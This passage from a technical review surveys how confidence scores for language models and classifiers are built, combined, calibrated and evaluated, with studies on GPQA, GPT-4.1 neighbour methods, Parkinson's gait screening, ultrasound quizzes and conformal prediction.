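Agreement was close to chance, and the composite beat closeness alone in only one setting, by 0.005. The other four features added almost nothing.

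The figures probably make agreement look worse than it is. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues counted a case as right if the option nearest to the reasoning was right, whatever the model had answered. Agreement among the model's answers is evidence about those answers, so it may be only weak evidence about an option the program chose. In a later comparison, the researchers always used the answer with the most votes among the samples. Across 18 settings, closeness to candidate answers then beat the share of votes by a median of 0.06, a much smaller gap than those in the table.

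The outside reference still mattered. When the researchers replaced the four answer options with reference points taken from the model's own answers, the AUROC of closeness on GPQA fell from 0.710 to 0.437 for Gemini and from 0.750 to 0.319 for Claude. But a list of four options that always includes the right answer is a lot of outside help, and most questions people ask a language model don't come with such a list.

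The relationship also depended on the window. In the last window of the reasoning on GPQA, it reversed, and the options closest to the text were more likely to be wrong. The researchers suggest that the model restates whichever answer it has settled on at the end, right or wrong. That would explain why closeness stops being informative there, but not why closer options would be wrong more often.

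Measuring how close the samples' embeddings are doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors either. A wrong answer can win whether or not any sample reached the right one. A good score should rank these two kinds of error about equally, with an AUROC near 0.5. Scores based on votes or embeddings were higher when no sample had reached the right answer, with AUROCs between 0.06 and 0.44. Stated confidence differed less between the two cases, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62.

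To test questions without a list of options, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues had a second language model propose possible answers. They then combined three scores:

- Coverage is how often the proposed answers include the correct one.
- Geometry covers both the closeness of the reasoning to the proposed answers and how far five pieces of reasoning favour the same answer.
- Verbalisation is the confidence that the model states after seeing its own reasoning.

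This combination of coverage, geometry and stated confidence did better than the five-feature composite. It beat the best single score in 17 of 18 settings, with a median gain of 0.05 and a median AUROC of 0.78. Adding coverage to the other two scores improved the predictions in all 18 settings, while adding geometry improved them in 16 and adding stated confidence in only 6.

However, coverage, on average the strongest of the three, may not be available in practice. A third language model checks whether the proposed answers include the correct one, apparently by comparing them with the known answer. If so, nobody could calculate coverage for a question whose answer is unknown, and the result in 17 of 18 settings overstates what a working system could achieve.

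### Neighbouring questions with known outcomes

Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, use questions the model has already been tested on as the outside reference. For each new question, their program finds the 20 most similar tested questions and records how similar each one is and whether the model answered it correctly. A logistic regression or random forest then combines this record with existing confidence scores to predict whether the new answer is right.

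Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.90, but it answered only 8 of the 20 past questions most similar to the new one correctly. A combiner can learn to lower the score in such cases, even when the similarity is very high. Schmaltz's count of well-predicted neighbours also uses similarity to find relevant past results. In a plain average, high similarity would instead raise the score.

The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model family from 2025, on four sets of questions. They also calculated three scores from 20 extra sampled answers to each question, including semantic entropy. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

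| Question set | Stated confidence | Stated confidence and neighbours | Best sampled-answer score | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.743 | 0.747 | 0.645 | 0.770 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 0.715 | 0.735 | 0.709 | 0.774 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.895 | 0.894 | 0.653 | 0.911 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.769 | 0.782 |

Across the three models and four sets, adding neighbours changed the AUROC of stated confidence by between −0.001 and +0.035, averaging +0.015. Adding the sampled-answer scores raised it by a further 0.057 on average. Most of the improvement therefore came from generating more output with the same model rather than from outside evidence.

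The full combination beat the best single score in 11 of the 12 cases and fell 0.004 short in the other. That is a better record than the UQLM ensemble's, perhaps because Mbacke and colleagues had thousands of graded answers and could use a more flexible combiner. The main comparison includes no version that uses the sampled answers without the neighbours, so we can't tell from it whether the neighbours still help once the sampled answers are available.

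Using whole embeddings was less successful. Mbacke and colleagues gave the combiner each question's full embedding as well as the summary of its neighbours, and found no consistent improvement. They also tested APRICOT, an earlier method that predicts correctness from embeddings of the question and answer. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.54, though they ran it with default settings and think tuning could improve it.

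The test questions came from the same four collections as the reference questions, so these results cover errors on familiar kinds of question. For an unfamiliar question, even the nearest neighbours might be too different for their outcomes to be relevant. The list of similarities could show this, but a combiner would need graded examples of such questions to learn how much to discount the neighbours.

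### Learned confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model can also learn from graded answers directly. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) fine-tuned ten open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine or arithmetic to examine what such training teaches. Before answering, each model had to predict its accuracy, defined as the probability it would give to the correct option. The test questions came from topics or difficulty levels absent from the training questions.

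Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, a score read from their internal values had a correlation of 0.73, but on many questions this score followed normalised-entropy confidence more closely than accuracy.

Accuracy and normalised-entropy confidence differ most when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives four options the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and the first option is wrong. Its accuracy, measured as the probability it gives the correct option, is 0.01, but its normalised-entropy confidence is 0.88. A trained score that follows entropy would be high even though the answer is almost certain to be wrong.

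Researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical subjects and tested it on others. The trained score correlated at 0.94 with normalised-entropy confidence and 0.81 with accuracy. It never fell below 0.25, the level of a random guess, although on many questions the model chose the same wrong option almost every time. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the score correlated at 0.84 with entropy confidence and 0.99 with accuracy.

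Yax and colleagues then used a separate encoder to measure the average cosine distance from each of 38,581 test questions to its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely the trained score matched entropy confidence instead of accuracy (correlation 0.49).

Part of what the models learned was therefore how well they did on particular kinds of question, and this knowledge did not carry over to other kinds. They could use entropy on any question. A score read from the middle of the network also followed entropy, though it largely lost the ability to follow accuracy, so the link to entropy was not simply copied from the final output.

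These results suggest that operators could also use embedding similarity to judge when a trained confidence score adds information. When new questions are far from the graded ones, the score has probably become little more than a measure of entropy, even if it seems independent. This check wouldn't identify the wrong answers, and it would need its own test, because a correlation of 0.49 leaves many exceptions.

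Phillips and colleagues trained and tested their probe on questions from the same collection, so its success with zero-entropy answers may have depended on the test questions resembling the training ones. On unfamiliar questions, the probe might mostly repeat the entropy score it supplements.

### Whether stated confidence adds to token probability

Many composite scores for language models include the confidence a model states in words, often because token probabilities are unavailable. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested what stated confidence adds when token probabilities are also available. Each model answered a multiple-choice question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know".

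The first experiment tested four models that answer without writing out their reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on two question sets. Base probability separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was usually better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer than whether the answer was correct. When the model gave its confidence as one of ten labels, its AUROC for standing by the answer was 0.05 to 0.26 higher than its AUROC for correctness. Base probability showed no consistent difference between the two.

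Kumaran also ran the kind of regression that Vickers and colleagues recommend for new medical markers, to predict correctness from base probability and two forms of stated confidence. Base probability alone accounted for 42 to 87 per cent of the explained variation, while stated confidence alone typically accounted for about 2 per cent. The rest was common to both.

A second check removed the part of stated confidence that base probability predicts linearly. The remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for predicting correctness, no better than chance, but 0.64 for predicting the later decision. For these models, adding stated confidence to a composite score that already includes base probability would provide almost no new information about errors. It might also make the score misleading, because the added signal reflects how likely the model is to commit to an answer, whether or not the answer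 is right.

The results differ for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such a model may settle on its answer while reasoning, so the probability of the final token reflects little of its earlier uncertainty. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them, stated confidence predicted correctness better than base probability did. Most of the strongest current models reason this way, so stated confidence may be worth including for them. In 15 of 16 cases, however, stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness.

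Stated confidence also performs very differently from one test to another. Its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.96 in the small test by Meyer and colleagues and 0.63 to 0.90 for the GPT-4.1 models. A composite that beats stated confidence on one set of questions may therefore have beaten only a weak baseline.

### Judgements by another model

When a service hides its model's probabilities, users can use another model's probabilities instead. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used probabilities from an open model as confidence scores for GPT-4's answers. On 9 of 12 question sets, these scores ranked the answers better than GPT-4's stated confidence did, even though the open model was weaker. Combining the two worked best on all 12 sets and raised accuracy, averaged over all levels of coverage, from 80.5 to 84.6 per cent.

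One of the clearer cases of an outside score adding information is an open model's probabilities improving on GPT-4's stated confidence. GPT-4's own probabilities were hidden, and the open model's scores might have added less to them than to its stated confidence.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a model has any special knowledge of its own errors. Language models trained to predict whether their own answers were right generally did no better than unrelated models trained to judge the same answers. The researchers then trained one model on graded answers from several others, and it learned patterns that applied across models and question sets. For predicting whether an answer was right, a record of past results seemed to matter more than access to the model that produced it.

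One explanation is that much of a confidence score measures how hard a question is, which an outside model can learn to estimate roughly as well as the answering model. The coverage score fits this explanation, since its median AUROC was 0.73 even though it uses none of the answering model's reasoning. A measure of difficulty is useful for deciding which answers to check, but it can miss questions that look easy and have a common wrong answer. Different models often make the same mistakes, so a second model may well be confident about the same false answer as the first.

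## How the score relates to calibration and accuracy

A composite score between 0 and 1 can be read as the chance that an answer is right only after someone has fitted it to outcomes. In the invented four-class case, the same three indicators gave a score of 0.72 when averaged with equal weights and 0.26 when multiplied, and there is no reason to think either number is the chance that the answer is right.

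If a team grades 500 answers that each have an average score near 0.72 and finds that 460 are right, a new answer with that score has about a 92 per cent chance of being right, provided it comes from the same mixture of inputs. A user who follows Chow's rule and wants to accept any answer with at least an 80 per cent chance of being right would therefore want to accept this one, but would reject it if they applied a threshold of 0.80 directly to the average score.

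### Rescaling the score

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to graded answers:

chance of being right = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score + b))).

With a = 8 and b = −3.2, scores of 0.40, 0.56 and 0.72 become 0.50, 0.78 and 0.93. As long as a is positive, a higher score always gives a higher probability, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve stay the same. A threshold of 0.60 on the old scale corresponds to 0.83 on the new one, and both flag the same answers. The user has to move the threshold, because if it stayed at 0.60, the system would start accepting answers with an old score of 0.56.

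Isotonic regression finds the rising series of steps that best fits the graded answers, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose four equal groups of answers, from lowest to highest score, are right 60, 75, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. The second group is right more often than the third despite its lower scores, so the method merges the two and gives both a probability of 72.5 per cent. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly.

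Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a temperature, usually chosen to minimise the average of −ln p on held-out data, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Scaling preserves the order of the base probabilities when there are two classes, but may not when there are more. Suppose an eight-class classifier gives one input probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 on two classes and almost nothing on the rest, and gives another input 0.65 on one class and 0.05 on each of the other seven. A temperature of 2 lowers the top probabilities to 0.55 and 0.34, so the second input now ranks below the first.

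Rescaling one component of a composite score can also change the order of the final scores. Suppose two answers to a two-class problem have base probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 and embedding similarities of 0.50 and 0.60. The second answer has the higher average, 0.750 against 0.745. After temperature scaling with a temperature of 2, the base probabilities are 0.91 and 0.75, and the first answer has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.68. A team can keep the order by rescaling only the finished score.

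### A badly calibrated score for gait screening

In *CogCBR*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept a confidence score with a very large calibration error because it still helped decide which cases a specialist should see. Their system screens for Parkinson's disease using pressure sensors in shoe soles. It finds the seven most similar people among earlier cases and takes a weighted vote of their diagnoses, with closer matches counting for more. The weighted share of votes for Parkinson's is the probability p, and the confidence score is 1 minus the entropy, in bits, of the distribution (p, 1 − p).

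This score is low even when p is accurate. If p is 0.80 and 80 per cent of such people have Parkinson's, the entropy confidence is only 0.28. At p = 0.50 it is zero, although half the answers would be right. On 115 people, 66 of whom had Parkinson's, the score had an expected calibration error of 0.491.

With only two possible diagnoses, entropy confidence ranks people in exactly the same order as the probability of the chosen diagnosis. An entropy threshold of 0.1 is the same as a probability threshold of about 0.68. The thresholds did sort the cases:

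| Minimum entropy confidence | Equivalent probability | People diagnosed automatically | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 115 | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 79 | 87.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 40 | 92.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 16 | 100% |

The last row is weak evidence, because 16 right answers out of 16 are compatible with an error rate of up to 17 per cent. The system gave one healthy person a Parkinson's probability of 0.90 because six of the seven most similar cases had the disease. Liu and colleagues use this case to illustrate the value of referral, but the system would refer this person only at the strictest threshold in the table, where it refers 99 of the 115 people.

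They then tried to obtain a true probability. For each test, they set aside a quarter of the training cases, about 26 people, to fit the rescaling. Accuracy starts slightly lower here because this left a smaller reference collection. The table includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better.

| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy |
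|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy confidence | 0.491 | 0.466 | 76.4% |
| Probability from the votes | 0.098 | 0.183 | 76.4% |
| The same, after isotonic regression | 0.088 | 0.197 | 72.1% |
| The same, after Platt scaling | 0.038 | 0.202 | 66.1% |
| Random forest's probability after Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.180 | 71.5% |

Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of the vote-based probability by more than half, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points, probably because it rescaled the probability of Parkinson's rather than the confidence in the chosen diagnosis. If the fitted curve raises a patient's probability of Parkinson's from 0.45 to 0.55, the order of the patients is unchanged but the diagnosis switches. The curve was fitted to only about 26 people, so some of those switches will be mistakes. A system can avoid these switches by keeping the original diagnosis and rescaling only the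 confidence in it.

Giving every person the average accuracy, 0.764, as their score would produce a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.180. The vote-based probability does worse on both measures, at 0.098 and 0.183. However, a constant score would not help a specialist decide whom to examine first.

### Calibration that makes errors harder to find

Some training methods improve calibration but can make confidence scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, tested several on image classifiers and found most of them useless or harmful for detecting errors. Label smoothing trains a network towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the right class. For a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC for error detection from 0.908 to 0.819. Mixup, which trains on blends of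 two images and their labels, lowered it to 0.869. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult examples, left it almost unchanged at 0.907.

Zhu and colleagues explain that these methods often reduce overconfidence by bringing average confidence into line with accuracy. If training lowers confidence in right answers at least as much as in wrong ones, average confidence moves closer to accuracy, but right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart by their confidence.

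The harm depends on where the user sets the threshold. A threshold that accepted 95 per cent of right answers also accepted about 45 per cent of the errors, with or without label smoothing. With mixup, it accepted 41 per cent. The lower AUROC therefore came from stricter thresholds, where some errors ranked above a large share of the right answers. Users who act only on the most confident predictions would be most affected.

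A later paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), extends the criticism to methods for detecting novel inputs and reports that many of these methods also made errors on familiar inputs harder to find. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling could not improve error detection, but Galil and others reported in 2023 that it could. The eight-class example shows how their results could differ, since temperature scaling sometimes changes the order of the answers.

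Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that the effect of calibration depends on its type. They measure how far a score falls short of a perfect ranking and divide the shortfall into several parts, including ranking error. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't reduce ranking error, and they find that temperature scaling rarely changes the order enough to matter. In their experiments, only methods that used richer features improved the ranking much. This supports adding an indicator such as embedding similarity in principle, because it can move an answer up or down relative to others with the same base probability, but those moves may not make the ranking more accurate.

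### Why calibration fails on novel inputs

Recalibration learns how often answers with a given score were right in the past. That relationship may not hold for a different kind of input. Suppose answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time on familiar inputs but only 20 per cent of the time on novel ones. If novel inputs come to make up 30 per cent of the answers with that score, accuracy in the group becomes

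0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62,

while the score remains 0.8. A novel share of one in six is enough to bring accuracy down to 70 per cent.

Calibration at a given score depends on the share of novel inputs among answers with that score, which can differ greatly from their share among all inputs. A good novelty signal could reduce this share by helping the system reject novel inputs. Suppose 1,000 answers have a score of 0.8, and 300 of them are for novel inputs. If the system uses embedding similarity to reject 240 of the novel inputs and 70 of the 700 familiar ones, about 75 per cent of the remaining 690 answers will be right, assuming that accuracy within each group stays the same. The calibration error at this score then falls from 18 percentage points to 5.

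Good calibration on familiar data does not guarantee that a model can recognise novel inputs. The classifier that *VOLTA* proposes had a calibration error of only 0.010 on familiar images, but its AUROC for detecting novel ones was 0.802.

Li and Hoiem (2020), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, measured the effect on novel inputs that still had a correct label. They trained one network to recognise gender in photographs of people aged 18 to 59 and tested it on younger and older people. They tested a second network on distinguishing cats from dogs in new breeds, and a third on sorting new kinds of animal into mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians. They chose the temperature using only familiar images.

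| Task | Errors on familiar, novel images | Calibration error on familiar images, before and after scaling | Calibration error on novel images, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8%, 14.7% | 0.013, 0.004 | 0.109, 0.087 |
| Cat or dog | 1.6%, 9.5% | 0.010, 0.004 | 0.078, 0.060 |
| Animal group | 10.4%, 29.1% | 0.048, 0.012 | 0.187, 0.118 |

Temperature scaling also helped on novel images, but much less than on familiar ones. On the gender task, the calibration error for novel images was 8 times that for familiar ones before scaling and about 22 times afterwards.

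Li and Hoiem also tried a simple way to include novelty in the score, setting each image's temperature to T₀ + T₁ × novelty so that unfamiliar images would get lower confidence. When they chose the two constants using familiar images, T₁ was usually zero, because the data contained too little novelty to show that the second term was needed. When they used novel images as well, this method beat both ordinary temperature scaling and an ensemble of ten calibrated networks tuned on the same data.

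A composite score has the same problem. A combiner trained only on familiar inputs may give similarity almost no weight, and recalibrating later on familiar inputs can't correct this. Li and Hoiem suggest collecting a small validation set from a different source. The resulting probabilities would be right only for a mix of inputs similar to that set, but they would probably be less overconfident on novel inputs.

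### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a score. The set should contain the right answer at least, say, 90 per cent of the time, and this guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

The common "split" version uses graded examples that the model did not train on. For each one, a team computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. With 99 examples, the team takes the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new input includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. An input with class probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 gets a set of two classes.

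The guarantee holds if the new case is the same kind of case as the 99 examples, because its value is then equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right answer. The same argument works if the team replaces the probability with a composite score for each possible answer. A poor score makes the sets larger, but they still have a 90 per cent chance of containing the right answer.

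This reasoning requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Novel inputs violate this assumption. They may tend to have higher values than the graded examples, in which case the right answer will be missing from their sets more often than the guarantee allows. An input with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set with one class, even if it resembles almost nothing in the training data. If the input is a bird of an unknown species, no set of known species can contain the right answer. If 30 per cent of inputs were of this kind and coverage of the others were 90 per cent, overall coverage would be 63 per cent.

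Filtering out inputs with low similarity may reduce the damage, but the team must apply the same filter to the graded examples before computing the threshold. Otherwise the accepted inputs and the examples will again differ.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to average coverage across inputs. If sets contain the right answer for 95 per cent of easy inputs and 45 per cent of hard ones, and one input in ten is hard, overall coverage is 90 per cent. The guarantee also does not mean that 90 per cent of single answers are right.

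The gait study shows the difference. With a target of 90 per cent, its sets contained the right diagnosis for 93.3 per cent of people, but the system's preferred diagnosis was right for only 77.0 per cent. So at least 16 per cent of people must have received a set with both diagnoses, from which a doctor learns only that the case is uncertain. The small excess over the target is roughly what rounding would produce. With 26 examples, the standard method uses the 25th smallest value, which gives an expected coverage of 25/27, or 92.6 per cent.

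### Stated confidence and agreement in ultrasound cases

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, tested the ranking and calibration of several confidence scores for language models. They gave 94 multiple-choice diagnostic quizzes with images to four models, all of which now have successors. Each model answered every quiz 20 times and stated its confidence each time.

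The researchers calculated normalised-entropy confidence from the 20 answers, and the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. They also devised a hybrid score, which multiplies each option's share of the answers by the model's average stated confidence in it and takes the highest result. If 12 of 20 answers choose the same option with an average stated confidence of 80 per cent, that option scores 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, then the calibration error.

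| Model | First stated confidence | Entropy confidence | Share of answers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532, 0.208 | 0.779, 0.119 | 0.790, 0.168 | 0.826, 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719, 0.176 | 0.755, 0.140 | 0.740, 0.206 | 0.767, 0.098 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.706, 0.340 | 0.671, 0.266 | 0.668, 0.304 | 0.676, 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597, 0.468 | 0.576, 0.377 | 0.577, 0.413 | 0.629, 0.356 |

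The hybrid had the highest AUROC for three models and the lowest calibration error for three. However, the lower calibration error is weak evidence that the hybrid contains more information. The hybrid multiplies two numbers that are at most 1, so it can't be higher than either of them. For overconfident models, almost anything that lowers the score will reduce the calibration error.

The hybrid's AUROC was 0.01 to 0.04 higher than that of the best other score in the table, but these gains are very uncertain because there were only 94 cases. For GPT-5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hybrid's AUROC runs from 0.67 to 0.87. Han and colleagues also note that they developed and tested the hybrid on the same quizzes. The hybrid may still be a good score, but the study needs repeating on other cases. All the hybrid's information comes from the model being judged, and collecting it is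 slow: GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds for one answer and about half an hour for 20.

### Accuracy and fair comparisons

The large calibration errors for GPT-4o partly reflect its low accuracy. Its first answer was right in 44 per cent of the ultrasound cases, compared with 74 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, the average of their first stated confidence would equal accuracy plus calibration error, or about 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for Gemini. GPT-4o would then have been slightly less confident than Gemini, but its calibration error was more than twice as large because it made many more mistakes.

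Accuracy has an even stronger influence on the area under the risk-coverage curve. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time and its score ranks answers at random. Its error rate is 5 per cent at every level of coverage, so the area is 0.05. Another model is right 70 per cent of the time and its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Its error rate is zero up to 70 per cent coverage and then rises to 30 per cent at full coverage, so the area is also 0.05 despite the perfect ranking.

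Like Shin and Kim, Rabanser and Papernot avoid this by comparing each score with the best possible ranking for the same model. If the model's overall accuracy is a, the best accuracy at coverage c is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c when c is higher. A model with 80 per cent overall accuracy can therefore reach at most 89 per cent accuracy at 90 per cent coverage. If it reaches 86 per cent, the shortfall is 3 percentage points. Part of that shortfall may be unavoidable, because when two diagnoses are equally likely given everything in the scan, no score can predict which one is right.

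AUROC does not depend directly on the number of errors, but it does depend on which errors remain. Suppose a model makes 150 errors that a score detects with an AUROC of 0.95 and 50 that it detects with an AUROC of 0.60, for a combined AUROC of 0.86. If a better model eliminates the 150 easy errors and little else changes, the AUROC falls to 0.60, and the score appears much worse even though the model makes only a quarter as many errors.

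A composite score and base probability should be tested on the same answers to the same inputs. The ultrasound study did not always do this. It tested first stated confidence against the model's first answer, and agreement against the most common answer. For Claude, the first answer was right in 46 cases and the most common answer in 52, so the AUROCs of 0.706 and 0.668 measure how well different sets of errors were detected.

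When a method changes the answers as well as the scores, it is fairer to compare systems by how many right and wrong answers they give at the same coverage. Suppose two systems each answer 800 of 1,000 questions. One gets 740 right and 60 wrong, while the other takes a majority vote and gets 750 right and 50 wrong. The second is better at this coverage, even if its confidence score has a lower AUROC. Some of the improvement may come from better answers rather than better selection of which questions to answer.
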